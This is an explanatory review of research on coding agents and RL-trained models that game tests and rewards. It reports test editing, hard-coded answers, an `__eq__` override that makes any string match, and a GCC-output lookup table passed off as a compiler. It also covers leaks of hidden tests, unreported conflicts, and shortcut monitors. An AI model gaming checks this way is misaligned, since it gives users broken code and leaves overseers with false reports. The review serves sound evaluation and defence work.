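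A heuristic uses some method but does not solve the problem in general. One kind solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but not blatant gaming. Gemini deleted test files only after its programs had passed, and those programs were correct, so the deletions were probably cleanup.

On these 145 problems, nine programs across the three agents passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case, three were heuristics, and two were clear cases of gaming because they contained test answers.

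The hidden tests exposed only four of the 33 programs Claude Code wrote that were heuristics or contained test answers. Of the rest, 26 failed the visible tests and three passed everything. The hidden tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, so they tended to miss the same errors. There were also at most ten of them, and a program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing ten random tests.

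The other nine problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several right answers, and others included inputs that the task rules out. Codex wrote test answers into its code on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast with the 145 sound problems is large. An agent has more reason to hard-code answers when it can't pass the tests honestly.

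GPT-5, used as a judge, detected reward hacking much better than the hidden tests did. On the problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the trial included only 12 examples of reward hacking, and people only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged, so a case that every method missed would probably have gone unnoticed.

The May 2026 version adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a common setup that uses the judge instead of hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all models, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the problems stay the same while models improve, so gaming may have shifted to harder problems rather than become rarer.

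### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass. They had a language model change the tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks in one of two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. In the median example, the test on [7] might now expect 8. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so the same input has to give both 7 and 8. They told the agents to follow the task description where the tests disagreed with it. An agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes, which should ideally be 0%.

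The experiment included eight models from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 passed 49%.

The agents had four main ways of passing. They edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, stored extra information so that the same call gave different answers, or changed what it means for two values to be equal. In one task, a single error code had to equal two different strings. GPT-5 solved this with a new class of object, which in simplified form is:

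```python
class ErrorCode:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return isinstance(other, str)
```

Python compares objects by calling `__eq__`, so an `ErrorCode` equals every string. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their passes. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes.

Small changes to the setup had large effects. All the figures below are for conflicting tests.

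| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | o3: over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | o3: 49% to 12% |

All the LiveCodeBench prompts forbade changing the tests. The loosest prompt also told the model to pass all of them, an impossible instruction, so some of the 92% may reflect a model choosing between two instructions. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The option to stop helped Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the two OpenAI models.

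Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, which mattered most for Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat in the other three ways. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

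A pass is much easier to interpret when the test is impossible, but some ambiguity remains. In one example, a test wrongly required a copied object to contain a different class from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the test and added a comment explaining why it had been wrong. This broke an explicit instruction, but it isn't evidence that the code was bad. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the recorded cases the model corrected a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want. In another case, Opus 4.1 followed a wrong test and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

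It therefore matters whether the model tells the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined this with newer models and 20 impossible coding tasks, each under several conditions. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas. Three models cheated 264 times in total and clearly explained the conflict in only 72 of those cases (27%). A message that all tests pass would be literally true in such a case, but the user would have no reason to look further.

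These rates apply only to broken tests, which a model cannot pass honestly, so they don't measure how often it games sound tests.

### Every feature works, but the system does not

EvilGenie's hidden tests resemble its visible ones, but in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), each visible test checks one feature and the hidden tests combine those features. Each of the 30 tasks is to build a complete system. The systems range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with a reference solution of about 110,000 lines. A task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden tests on average, and the reference solution passes them all.

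One task is to build an SQL database. The visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A hidden test might run a query like this one:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM staff JOIN departments ON staff.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10
```

Agents often wrote separate code for each feature. In databases written this way, the grouping code worked on a single table but could not find a column, such as `departments.name`, that came from a join. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

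Visible scores were close to 100% for most combinations of agent and search method, so they hardly distinguished the combinations. Hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, for example, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three search methods.

The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level a tenth of runs exceed) rose by about 27 points. In the abstract, this figure is 28 and is not identified as a 90th percentile. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length alone is a poor predictor of the gap in any one run.

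Each search method repeatedly asked the agent to improve its program. One worked on a single version, another also kept the version with the best visible score, and a third, AIDE, branched from the best version so far. More steps did not close the gap between visible and hidden test scores with any method. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew late in the search, and the largest gaps often grew too.

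In one run on the C compiler task, the search chose a worse program over a better one. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The new program looked up each test program it received and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selects programs by their score on the visible tests, so it chose the table over the real compiler.

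Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier experiments on GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in training a neural network. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. In 73.8% of runs, the kernel became faster but the training did not. They count all of these runs as reward hacking, but some have an innocent explanation. If a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5% of that time, which is hard to measure.

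Both experiments are relevant to intermediate execution signals, because a test of one feature is a partial signal about the whole system. A reward for each working feature would have given full marks to the database that failed 65% of the combined tests. Checking more parts does not solve this, because the fault lies in how the parts share information. Gabor and colleagues describe an early case with an even simpler partial check. GenProg had to sort a list, but the checker tested only whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed by returning an empty list. The sorting check that exposes program B has the same weakness unless it also checks that no elements are missing.

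Adding combined tests to the visible suite had mixed results. On the SQL task, it cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to guide it, and can backfire when the work is too hard. GenProg found no patch under stronger tests, which fits the second case.

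### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because the hidden tests add no requirements to the task description. But a gap may only show that the agent could not build the system. Suppose an agent writes a program without gaming the tests, and the program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It would pass 95% of the tests of single features, 77% of those that combine five features and 60% of those that combine ten. The gap would be 18 or 35 points, and it would grow as the features interact more, which one would expect in larger systems.

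Much of the evidence from SpecBench fits this explanation. Weaker models reached nearly the same visible scores as stronger ones but had larger gaps. When Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Much more often, features worked only in isolation or the code missed edge cases. They describe the isolated features as a natural result of optimising for separate checks, not as deliberate hacking.

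A compiler can have a gap on SpecBench without having overfitted to its visible tests, as the paper's own comparison with a compiler from outside the benchmark also shows. Claude Opus 4.6 had written this compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite, so nobody had optimised it against SpecBench's visible tests. It still scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid C programs that it compiled instead of rejecting, because the suite used to develop it contained only valid ones. The gap might have been larger with entirely new tests, since 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that suite.

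In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, stronger models generally cheated more. The two results are compatible. Stronger models are better at building a working database, which shrinks the gap in SpecBench. They are also better at finding workarounds for ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests, which no model can pass honestly. Neither result shows whether stronger models are more or less inclined to game tests in general.

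The effect of difficulty also depends on whether the tasks can be solved. Zhong and colleagues used impossible tasks and found more cheating on those whose original versions were easier. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used hard but solvable problems and found that attempts to obtain the answer instead of deriving it were concentrated on the hardest ones. An easier impossible task mainly offers simpler code in which to find a workaround, whereas a model has less need of a workaround on an easy task that can be solved. Inability and gaming can therefore both explain a result, as when Codex wrote its lookup table after its real compiler had reached only 53%.

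A better way to separate inability from cheating is to keep the model's ability fixed and change something else. Strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench problems without significantly changing its scores on the original ones, so the drop must come from a change in behaviour rather than programming ability. Researchers could run a similar trial on SpecBench, telling agents to list any features that do not work together and letting them stop early. If the agents then reported the failures that the hidden tests find, inability to recognise those failures would be a less likely explanation for the original gap. If the failures remained and the agents had not detected them, inability would be the better explanation.

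The researchers did something similar in the earlier GPU experiments, where they asked the model at certain points to review its own work for signs of reward hacking. The share of runs in which only the visible score improved fell from 78.5% to about 60% in two of four settings and did not fall in the other two. On a set of algorithm problems, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% in one setting. These uneven results suggest that most of the gap did not come from shortcuts the model recognised and could easily give up, although the model may also have been a poor judge of its own work.

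The table sets out what each design can distinguish.

| | EvilGenie | ImpossibleBench | SpecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Fails a hidden test, edits a test file, or a judge objects | Passes a contradictory test | Hidden score below visible score |
| Can honest work trigger it? | Yes, through slow code or a missed edge case | Rarely, through a misread task | Yes, often |
| What separates gaming from honest error | Reading the code | The test itself, in most cases | Reading the code |
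| What it can miss | Heuristics that pass every test | Attempts to cheat that fail, and gaming of sound tests | Faults that neither set of tests covers |

Gaming and inability need different remedies, because clearer instructions or restricted access to the tests can reduce gaming but won't help a model that can't do the work.

Detecting cheating by reading the code is hardest in large systems, where the gaps between visible and hidden test results are widest. In trials by Zhong and colleagues, language-model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild whole programs, had nine judges look for cheating when the models had internet access. For the three stronger models, a majority of the judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the original source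 code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

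## Experiments that train models on test suites with known holes

Rajan's audit found many tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, but it could not show whether training on such tasks makes a model worse. Testing that requires two training runs that differ only in their tests. Zhang ran this experiment in 2026 on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, after registering the main predictions and the rules for judging them.

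### The same training with two test suites

Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 tasks. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, random seeds, settings and amount of computation. After five runs of each kind, Zhang tested the models on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, and scored them all with the extra tests.

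The models trained on the extra tests did better by 0.20 percentage points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any loss below 1.5 points, so training on the weak tests met that standard.

The standard was generous, though, because training had raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it. The experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but weak tests may still have reduced the gain from training noticeably.

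The training rewards differed much more than the final scores. In the runs with the original tests, 50.0% of programs passed both suites and 8.8% passed only the original tests, so 58.8% earned a reward. In the other runs, 50.4% of programs earned one. The difference of 8.37 points consists almost entirely of false positives.

Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the upper bound on the average loss was again below 1.5 points. For Llama, the upper bound was higher on the MBPP tasks alone.

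An average could also hide damage on particular kinds of task. On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests had known holes, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher, but the DeepSeek models scored 1.39 points lower in the corresponding comparison. These results show no consistent sign of such damage.

### What the extra reward paid for

A program that passes the original tests and fails an extra one may still be correct, because the extra tests have faults too. One MBPP task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The expected results in MBPP+ come from a buggy reference solution, which gives 0 for "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. A correct program would fail 48 of the task's 102 extra tests. Other extra tests use inputs that the task rules out, or inputs so large that a correct but slow program runs out of time.

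Zhang therefore examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and judged 1,342 (47.6%) to be genuinely wrong. The interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the false positives cluster in a few tasks. The share was 45.4% for DeepSeek and 62.8% for Llama, whose programs were checked least thoroughly. The Qwen figure started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests, so further checking might lower it again.

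The experiment compares a suite that accepts many wrong programs with one that also rejects some correct ones. It also used the extra tests to score the final models, which may have slightly favoured the models trained on those tests.

A small audit before training predicted which tasks would have more false positives. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

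The audit helps target repairs, since fixing the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives. But sixteen samples are too few to rule out holes in a task's tests. Programs written during training revealed holes in 74 tasks that the audit had not flagged.

### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

The audit's success suggests that the errors existed before training. Zhang concludes that training selected incorrect programs the model already tended to write, and did not teach it new ways to exploit the tests.

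A small calculation shows what selection alone would do. Suppose a model writes a correct program 40% of the time, a wrong one that passes 7% of the time, and one that fails 53% of the time. An update makes every passing program 1.5 times as likely and reduces the failing ones to make room:

| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong, but passes | 7% | 10.5% |
| Fails | 53% | 29.5% |
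| Wrong share of those that pass | 14.9% | 14.9% |

Let c be the share of programs that are correct and w the share that are wrong but pass the tests. If an update multiplies both by k, the share of passing programs that are wrong stays at kw/(kc + kw) = w/(c + w). If this continued until every program passed, the share of correct programs would reach c/(c + w). The precision formula gives the same ceiling for a search that resamples until a program passes.

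The Qwen runs fit this pattern. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Wrong programs that pass can become more common even when their share of rewarded programs stays constant. In the example, the model writes them 1.5 times as often after the update as before.

Other evidence also favours selection. Zhang looked at 11 tasks on which false positives persisted and sampled new programs from the untrained models. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single program that earned the reward. A search for signs of deliberate gaming found none.

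Training for longer did not change the result. Zhang trained DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps, with three runs for each kind of reward, and found no growth in false positives. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to rule out a substantial rise, but a rise of about four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

The calculation assumes that an update favours all passing programs equally, and real training may not. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a competition between kinds of solution, in which the kind that is most common at the start crowds out others that earn the same reward. In the median example, the two-test suite accepts both A and B, so under this model a language model that starts out writing B more often than A would end up writing only B. Zhang's runs contained the conditions for this outcome. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with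 at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests.

### Random errors average out

Much of the research on faulty rewards has studied random errors, which are less harmful because they favour no particular wrong program. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted the rewards while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. Their main experiment reversed all the test results in a group with probability p, with a new random choice each time the problem came up.

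Leaving aside penalties for badly formatted answers, such a reversal turns every advantage A into −A. The average advantage is therefore

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With p = 20%, the average update is 60% of its normal size but still points in the right direction. The model trained without noise passed 89.0% of the validation tests. Models trained with up to 20% noise stayed within one point of this, and at 30% they lost two points. At 40%, the loss was much larger. The intervals are wide enough that the loss at 20% noise could be almost three points.

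The pattern of the errors also mattered. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual programs, 10% noise lowered the best score to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed whole groups. Reversing individual results can put a worse program ahead of a better one in the same group, while reversing the whole group keeps the size of the differences and changes only their sign. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

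The "clean" reward in this experiment was MBPP's original test suite, so the results show how well a model still learns to pass that suite, including its holes. Plesner and colleagues state that their noise does not represent errors that persist across attempts.

Rad and colleagues derive a threshold for random errors. Their measure of test quality is J = a − f, the difference between the chances that a correct and a wrong program pass, written as in the precision formula. If p is now the share of wrong programs a model writes for a problem, the simplest version of their theory gives

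dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor other than J is positive whenever the model writes both correct and wrong programs. The share of wrong programs therefore falls if J is above zero, stays the same at zero and rises below it.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

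| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The threshold appears where the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that noise only slows learning, so that every model with J above zero eventually reaches the same accuracy. The experiment cannot confirm this because the noisy runs had not caught up when training ended.

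In Zhang's Qwen runs, the original tests accepted about 18% of the programs that failed the stricter standard, which gives a J of roughly 0.82. The theory therefore predicts improvement, and the models did improve. But the 18% is an average, and the rate for a particular wrong program can differ from it. The median programs A and B both always pass, so J between them is zero however good the suite is on average.

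### Errors that repeat

Persistent errors can do far more damage when the same trick works on every problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors of this kind into the grader for a task of adding and subtracting decimal numbers, which they chose because a script can check the true answer exactly. The table gives accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps.

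| Error in the grader | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 93.0% | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
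| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Before training | 16.2% | 20.6% |

Wrongly rejecting answers did little lasting harm as long as the models could earn the reward another way. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

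Wrongly accepting answers was worse. In these runs, a particular word earned the reward regardless of the answer. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and mostly kept their correct reasoning, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, it gave no signal for further improvement. When the word was "python", the models began to write code and then made up its output, so training replaced a working method with a faulty one.

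Egashira and colleagues trained models with graders that accepted any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. They attribute the difference in results between phrases to how good the answers containing each phrase were before training. Answers with "to the result" were better than average, and rewarding the phrase left OLMo at 68% accuracy. Answers with "reason step by" were worse than average, often because the model was repeating its instructions, and rewarding that phrase cut accuracy to 2%. "Let me verify" also appeared in worse answers, but it was less common and faded away during training without doing harm.

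The error rate before training therefore predicted the result poorly. In another test, a grader accepted nearly correct answers that erred in only one direction, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a grader that accepted both, but it produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them consistently in one direction.

The calculation in which the share of wrong programs stays constant also doesn't apply to a trick that works on every task. Suppose a model uses such a trick in 1% of its attempts and always gets the reward, while its honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. If each round of training makes the model use each approach in proportion to the rewards that approach earned, the odds of the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.3 per round. After four rounds they have risen from 1:99 to about 1.25:1, so the model uses the trick in about 55% of its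 attempts. By contrast, a wrong median function doesn't help with the next MBPP task, so a model can carry over much less from it.

When Egashira and colleagues used the exact grader for one training step in ten, the models that had levelled off mostly resumed learning. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". In most cases the models kept the trick and combined it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both graders.

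### Finding the errors that training rewards

Someone training a model on an imperfect suite usually sees only the programs and their rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that this information is in general not enough to detect wrong programs that pass the tests, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. In the median example, the rewards for A and B would be the same if B were correct.

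The missing information has to come from outside the tests, so Moya and colleagues propose checking some of the programs separately and using the results to correct the training signal. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the original reward, it makes wrong answers that pass the tests less likely and correct answers more likely. In experiments with simplified learning problems and one language model, checking only part of the output was enough to achieve both.

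Language models could do some of this checking, but perhaps not for programs as sophisticated as their own. Zhang asked two models to read code, without running it, and distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the tests. Each score is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. On programs by the small trained models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 89% and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 79%. On their own programs they scored 62% and 64%, and they did no better on each other's. The stronger models' mistakes therefore seem harder to spot, whoever is judging, although the evidence is limited to two judges and one benchmark.

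### When a model learns to game the tests

Zhang measured only how well the models programmed, which would not show whether a model that learns to cheat on its tests also starts to misbehave in other situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported such misbehavior in a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Zhang cites the study as evidence that learning to game a reward can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions well beyond the original task.

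*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern in separate experiments. Scores for misaligned behavior rose clearly around the time a model began to game its reward, but not in runs where the model never learned to do so. This is a correlation, and the runs with gaming may have differed in other ways.

More direct evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present gaming the reward as acceptable. Models trained this way were about as well behaved on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to game. What a model learns from gaming a test therefore seems to depend partly on whether the gaming violated its instructions.

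A less direct version of this remedy failed. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on synthetic documents meant to convince it that gaming is compatible with good behavior. The model then expressed this belief far more often, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, and judged its own gaming more favorably. But the documents did not inoculate it against wider misalignment, so a model can evidently agree with a statement without applying it during training.

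*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether inoculation also stops the gaming itself. The model has to write an arithmetic expression in one file, but it can also change a second file, which contains the test. During training, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt encouraging the model to use this loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then gamed the test in nearly 100% of training attempts. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the gaming almost disappeared.

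This limits the spread of the behavior but does not fix the reward. A model that games nearly every training problem rarely earns reward by solving one honestly, so it has little opportunity to improve at the task. Its training score would be close to perfect but would not measure its ability.

Zhang may have found so little harm because the models had just 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks were short, and most runs lasted only 400 steps. Larger models can find exploits that small ones cannot, and longer tasks offer more opportunities for exploits. Zhang does not claim that the result holds beyond these conditions.

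But small models and short training don't fully explain this. Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model had 1.7 billion parameters and collapsed within 500 steps. The grader in that experiment had a hole that worked on every problem, whereas the holes in MBPP differ from task to task. The model also has to find the hole by chance. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, it never wrote the word, so the hole had no effect.

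The type of error matters too. Most of Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, similar to program B, so rewarding them gave the model no obvious lesson about cheating. Changing a test file is more clearly cheating, especially if the instructions forbid it. Zhang suggests that this difference in meaning may be what makes gaming lead to wider misbehavior, and the results of inoculation prompting support the idea. But Zhang did not test the trained models for misbehavior outside programming, so its absence in those runs is an assumption.

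Adding a general exploit to Zhang's design would help separate these explanations. One group of models could train on MBPP's ordinary holes, and another on a grader that also accepts any program that exits early with the success code. If the exploit spread in the second group, with the same model size, tasks and number of steps as the first, scale could not be the main reason for Zhang's result. Testing both groups for misbehavior elsewhere would show whether rewarding honest mistakes has any of the wider effects of rewarding deliberate gaming.

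## Gaming reported in real evaluations and training runs

Researchers built ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie to reveal gaming, so the rates measured there may not hold in ordinary work. Developers and outside evaluators also come across gaming during other tasks, such as measuring a new model's ability or training it to fix bugs.

### An estimate that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes.

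METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
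| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The first two figures suggest a time horizon below 30 hours, and the third suggests one above 30 hours.

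Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, although some models cheat on tasks they could have solved. Counting it as success assumes that the model would have succeeded. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. In this case, discarding the runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

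METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and the highest is well beyond the range in which it trusts results from its tasks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The lowest estimate is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

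In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. A grader that runs trial submissions can therefore leak such information before the model submits its final program. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than 30% of evaluation runs, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* by Wang and colleagues. The models' methods included inspecting the functions that were running and replacing parts of a program during the run. This rate applies only to the tasks and instructions used in those runs. METR notes in its 2026 report that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

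### Shortcuts during training

The most detailed catalogue of gaming comes from *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), in which the developer studied how its own model, Qwen-Turbo, fixed bugs from real code repositories, using tasks from its training data. An automated review searched the model's trajectories for seven kinds of behavior that can produce a pass without a legitimate fix. Of all trajectories, 60.0% passed the tests.

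| Behavior | Share of trajectories | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the grading setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
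| Altering what the tests accept | 3.7% | 47.3% |

These behaviors are warning signs, but some have innocent explanations. For example, programmers often read a repository's history to find out when a bug appeared.

Five of the seven behaviors were associated with below-average pass rates. The Qwen researchers attribute this to their precautions, such as removing later changes from the repositories' histories. Another possible reason is that the model took shortcuts mostly on tasks it was already failing. *Coding or Cheating?* found such attempts mostly on the hardest problems, even where the answer could not leak. A low pass rate doesn't show that a shortcut was useless, because the model might have done worse without it.

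A behavior with a low pass rate can still earn rewards often. Trajectories that fitted the code to the visible tests and passed made up 15.5% of the total (30.0% × 51.6%), or about a quarter of all passing trajectories.

The researchers then trained another version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor. The monitor checks the commands the model ran, the files it opened or edited and its network access, and reduces the reward when these match a known shortcut. Periodically, a language-model agent reviews a sample of trajectories for new shortcuts, and the recurring ones go on the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the first two.

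| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scored almost 8 points higher on the tests, so someone who looked only at the results would have chosen it. Its total pass rate could keep rising during training even as the share of passes without a detected shortcut fell sharply near the end.

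The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the monitor both shaped the training and measured the result. If the model learned shortcuts that weren't on the monitor's list, the monitor would miss them and count those passes as clean. Updating the list regularly reduces this risk. It would be a stronger check if people or systems that had no part in the training reviewed the final model's trajectories.

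### Whether any fixed reward can last

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. At first, code that passes the tests mostly does what the user wants, so the reward teaches the model to program. As the model improves, it also finds more ways to pass without doing the task. Adding a new check makes the reward effective again until the model finds ways around that check too.

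A good grader must be practical to run at scale, reflect what the user wants, and withstand optimisation pressure. The Qwen researchers argue that existing graders usually meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit but cover only part of what the user wants. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow and expensive for training.

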